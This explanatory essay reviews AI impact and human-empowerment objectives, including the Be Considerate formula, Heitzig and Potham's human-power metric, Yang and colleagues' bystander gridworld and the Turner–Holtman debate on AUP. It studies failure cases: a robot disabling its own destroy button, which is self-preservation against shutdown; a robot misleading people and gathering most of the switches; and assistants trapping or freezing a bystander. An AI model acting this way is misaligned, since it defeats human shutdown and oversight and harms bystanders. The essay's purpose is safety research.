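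The formula rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. To remove the reward for helping, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state). They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it for others, who enter from different places. Under the original formula, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If the reward depends on the worst-off person, the agent minimises the longest walk anyone has to the doll. If helping earns no reward, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, since moving it would make things worse for somebody.

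One fault of the method is that an agent may do best by never finishing. If the others will receive a reward of −25 after it finishes and idling carries no penalty, it can avoid that loss by idling for ever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty for the agent and it doesn't discount future rewards. They offer no general remedy for differences in reward scale, which let a person whose rewards run into the thousands outweigh everyone else.

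An earlier method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), needs less information. The agent estimates another's value by working out what reward it would get if the two swapped places. This assumes that both want at least some of the same things. The method could also fail at the factory stairs, where a robot that imagined itself in the worker's place, but with its own lifting arms, would not see the pallet as an obstacle.

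### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to avoid guessing what people want. Their robot has no task of its own. It tries to keep people able to reach many different goals, whichever they turn out to have.

For each possible goal, such as standing in a certain room, the robot estimates the probability C that the person would reach it if they wanted to. The person's power, in bits, is then

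power = log₂ (sum over goals of C²)

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits. Squaring C gives more weight to reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, gives log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The robot models people as imperfect choosers who act partly from habit and partly by a rule that favours better actions without always picking the best. For example, if each item on a menu leads to a different goal, and a person is ten times as likely to pick the item they want as any one of the others, they have 0.7 bits of power with two items and 1.5 with nine. With a hundred items they have −0.2, because they would usually pick the wrong one. The robot would therefore offer about nine items.

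To combine people's power, the robot adds up 1/2^power over everyone and tries to keep the sum small. If two people have two certain options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's choice and giving the other a million options would raise it to 1.000001, so the robot won't do it. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect a person's last binary choice.

The protection is weaker when more people are involved. With three such people, the sum starts at 1.5, and taking away one person's choice to give the other two a million options each lowers it to 1.000002. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later version of the proposal, shows that if the sum uses 1/2^(ξ × power), one person's loss of a binary choice cannot be offset by any gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with the same choice. To protect one person against a million others, designers would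 have to set ξ to about 20.

Finally, the robot adds up the results over future time steps, discounting later ones and penalising power that varies a lot over time. It maximises the total "softly", usually picking the better action but sometimes a worse one. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their formula may miss something important about power, and a robot that maximised it fully could then do great harm.

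They trained such a robot in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that the calculation can lead a robot to help, but the world had only one person and one obvious obstacle, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would treat people whose interests conflict.

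### A helper that ends up with most of the switches

The sum includes people's power but not the robot's. Heitzig and Potham illustrate a possible consequence with a row of closed boxes full of switches. Each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. Only the robot can open the boxes, and people can use only the switches it hands over. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot can read the other labels but can't explain them.

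Suppose each box holds ten switches, three of them with readable labels. The robot opens a box and hands over those three, because each gives the person another binary choice. Handing over the other seven would take time and give the person nothing they could use, so the robot keeps them and moves on to the next box. After five boxes, the person controls 15 aspects of the world and the robot controls 35. The robot didn't set out to acquire the 35, and it doesn't flip them because it doesn't know which settings the person would like and flipping them would delay the next box.

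In a second version, the next box opens only after someone has flipped all the leftover switches from the last one. The robot then also uses its power, but only to get more switches for the person. In a third version, some switches destroy the world. A soft maximiser occasionally flips one of these by mistake, so if they become more common with each box, the robot eventually does better to stop opening boxes. A softer maximiser has reason to stop sooner, but is also more likely to open another box by accident.

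AUP would count the 35 switches as a gain in the robot's abilities, although the penalty would be small if the boxes would still have been available later. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accepts the example's conclusion and adds that it is debatable whether power-seeking is a problem when people also gain power. This position is reasonable as long as the robot keeps following the same policy, but its 35 switches matter more than the person's 15 if its model of people is wrong or somebody else takes control of it.

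The same calculation can lead the robot to prevent its own destruction. Because a paused robot can help again later and a destroyed one can't, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it. In one worked example, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance per step of pressing each working button. The robot then never enables the destroy button. If the chance of the person pressing that button is only 0.1%, the robot enables it only if the person could reach at least 92 goals alone. The original AUP penalty, by contrast, is meant to discourage the robot from disabling such buttons.

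The robot may also have an incentive to mislead people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or not. If both know what the other will do, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a probability of ⅓. If each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability ¾. The sum the robot minimises is 1 + 9 = 10 in the honest case and about 3.6 in the deceptive one. They suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs.

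### A helped user and a bystander

Most AI assistants work for one person at a time, and helping that person can harm someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives.

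Yang and colleagues trained the assistant only to help the user. One version helped the user towards their current goal, and the other maximised the user's empowerment, here meaning how much the user's moves affect where they end up three steps later. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

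| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost, with a standard error of up to 5 points. A slight loss counts the same as a total one.

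In runs from the worst layouts, one assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. An assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to freeze them.

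Part of the measured loss depends on the baseline. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for that corner. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box alone counts as a loss. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the measured loss in this layout would be zero.

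Changing the objective made the largest difference when the assistant could freeze people, cutting the rate from 96% to 27%. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which a person needs a key to enter a goal. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The new objective increased it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The average improvement was fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations, but the user collected significantly less reward. The experiment gave both people equal weight, and the method does not determine whether that is right. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowded building.

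They argue that AUP and relative reachability could miss such losses even in principle, because these measures don't depend on whether the bystander's own choices make a difference. For example, a powered wheelchair might visit every room on a fixed timetable, whatever its occupant does with the joystick. The occupant would still get to every room but no longer decide when. However, as Amodei and colleagues noted, empowerment ignores how large a choice's consequences are.

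### How much human value does a measure need?

Turner has replied that proposals of this kind go further than safety requires. In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, he distinguished two purposes of an impact measure, preventing catastrophic power-seeking and preventing side effects. He again wanted to solve power-seeking first, because he thought preventing a superhuman agent's side effects was otherwise hopeless. He thought that designers shouldn't need to account for other agents' power directly in order to prevent power-seeking, and that the smallest workable design would just keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

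This requirement is smaller because it needs no model of human goals or behaviour. It could also be safer, because such a model can be wrong. If the designers of a human-power measure overestimate how well people cope with many new options, their robot will overwhelm people while calculating that their power is rising. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. A robot that only has to keep its own power low can't make this mistake. Turner also has a standard of success centred on people, which requires that switching the AI on leave a person no less able to achieve any goal in a chosen range. The robot that blocks the stairs fails this test without gaining any power, so restraining the agent's power is not enough to pass it.

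Koen Holtman, who wrote *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, disagreed with Turner in the same comments. He asked how a machine should choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons and some number of cats. He doubted that designers could reproduce people's definite views about this by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

Suppose an agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) is driving a car that must hit either one person or twenty pigeons. Each of the 21 can end up alive or dead, so the agent could bring about any of 2²¹ combinations, and a random auxiliary goal gives each combination a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent kills the pigeons, only two combinations remain, and the best available reward falls from almost 1 to ⅔ on average. If it kills the person, 2²⁰ remain, and the average falls by less than a millionth.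 AUP would therefore penalise killing the pigeons far more and steer the car into the person.

Turner accepted part of this, agreeing that a full solution to side effects would need some account of what things mean to people, both for choices such as the one between pigeons and cats and for damage too far away to change the agent's options. Holtman's other objection is that power-seeking becomes catastrophic when at least two parties with different goals compete in the same world, so researchers need models with at least two parties to study it, though the agent need not contain such a model. To define one of his own safety properties, about who controls an agent's future reward, Holtman had to describe more of the world than the agent's reward function did.

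Krakovna takes a position between the two. She wants as little human judgement in the measure as possible but thinks designers probably can't avoid it entirely. She judges an impact measure by whether it is easier to design than a full account of what people value. An agent might learn suitable weights from how people have arranged the world, without anyone writing them down. Limiting what the agent can perceive would also remove irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules, but a limit set at the level of human perception might hide a poisonous gas. Holtman replied that a measure can contain a great deal of human judgement without appearing to. A "dislike" button sends the agent a single bit, but the person deciding when to press it draws on everything they know about good and bad outcomes.

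The people-centred measures also contain such judgements, in different places:

| Measure | What it needs to know about people | Where designers must make a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Be Considerate* | What they would gain or lose in each final state | The caring coefficients and the scale of each person's rewards |
| Long-term human power | How they would act for each possible goal | Who counts as human, and how strongly to protect the weakest |
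| Joint empowerment | Which actions they can take | The weights of the user and the bystander |

Under the human-power measure, the robot would spare the person on the road, because death removes all of a person's options, which sharply raises the sum. The pigeons would count only as far as people's possible goals involve them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people really have and gives those more weight. That would make the robot more useful, but it would again have to model human goals.

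Experiments could test some of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues did not train an assistant with a penalty on its own power, but their grid would be a good place to try it. Turner's view would gain support if the bystander's losses stayed small and temporary while the assistant still did useful work. Large losses with no gain in the assistant's power, as at the factory stairs, would support the case for measuring other people's abilities directly. Because Turner's claim is mainly about catastrophes, a fair test would also need to include something worth seizing, such as control of every door in the building.

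Researchers could also give a human-power robot a deliberately inaccurate model of people. Turner's simpler requirement would look much safer if small errors made the robot harmful, but his argument would be weaker if the robot only became gradually less useful. Researchers could put many assistants in one building to test the risk that each takes a little from the same bystander without becoming powerful itself. For the pigeons and cats, it would help to test whether weights learned in one environment still match people's judgements in another.
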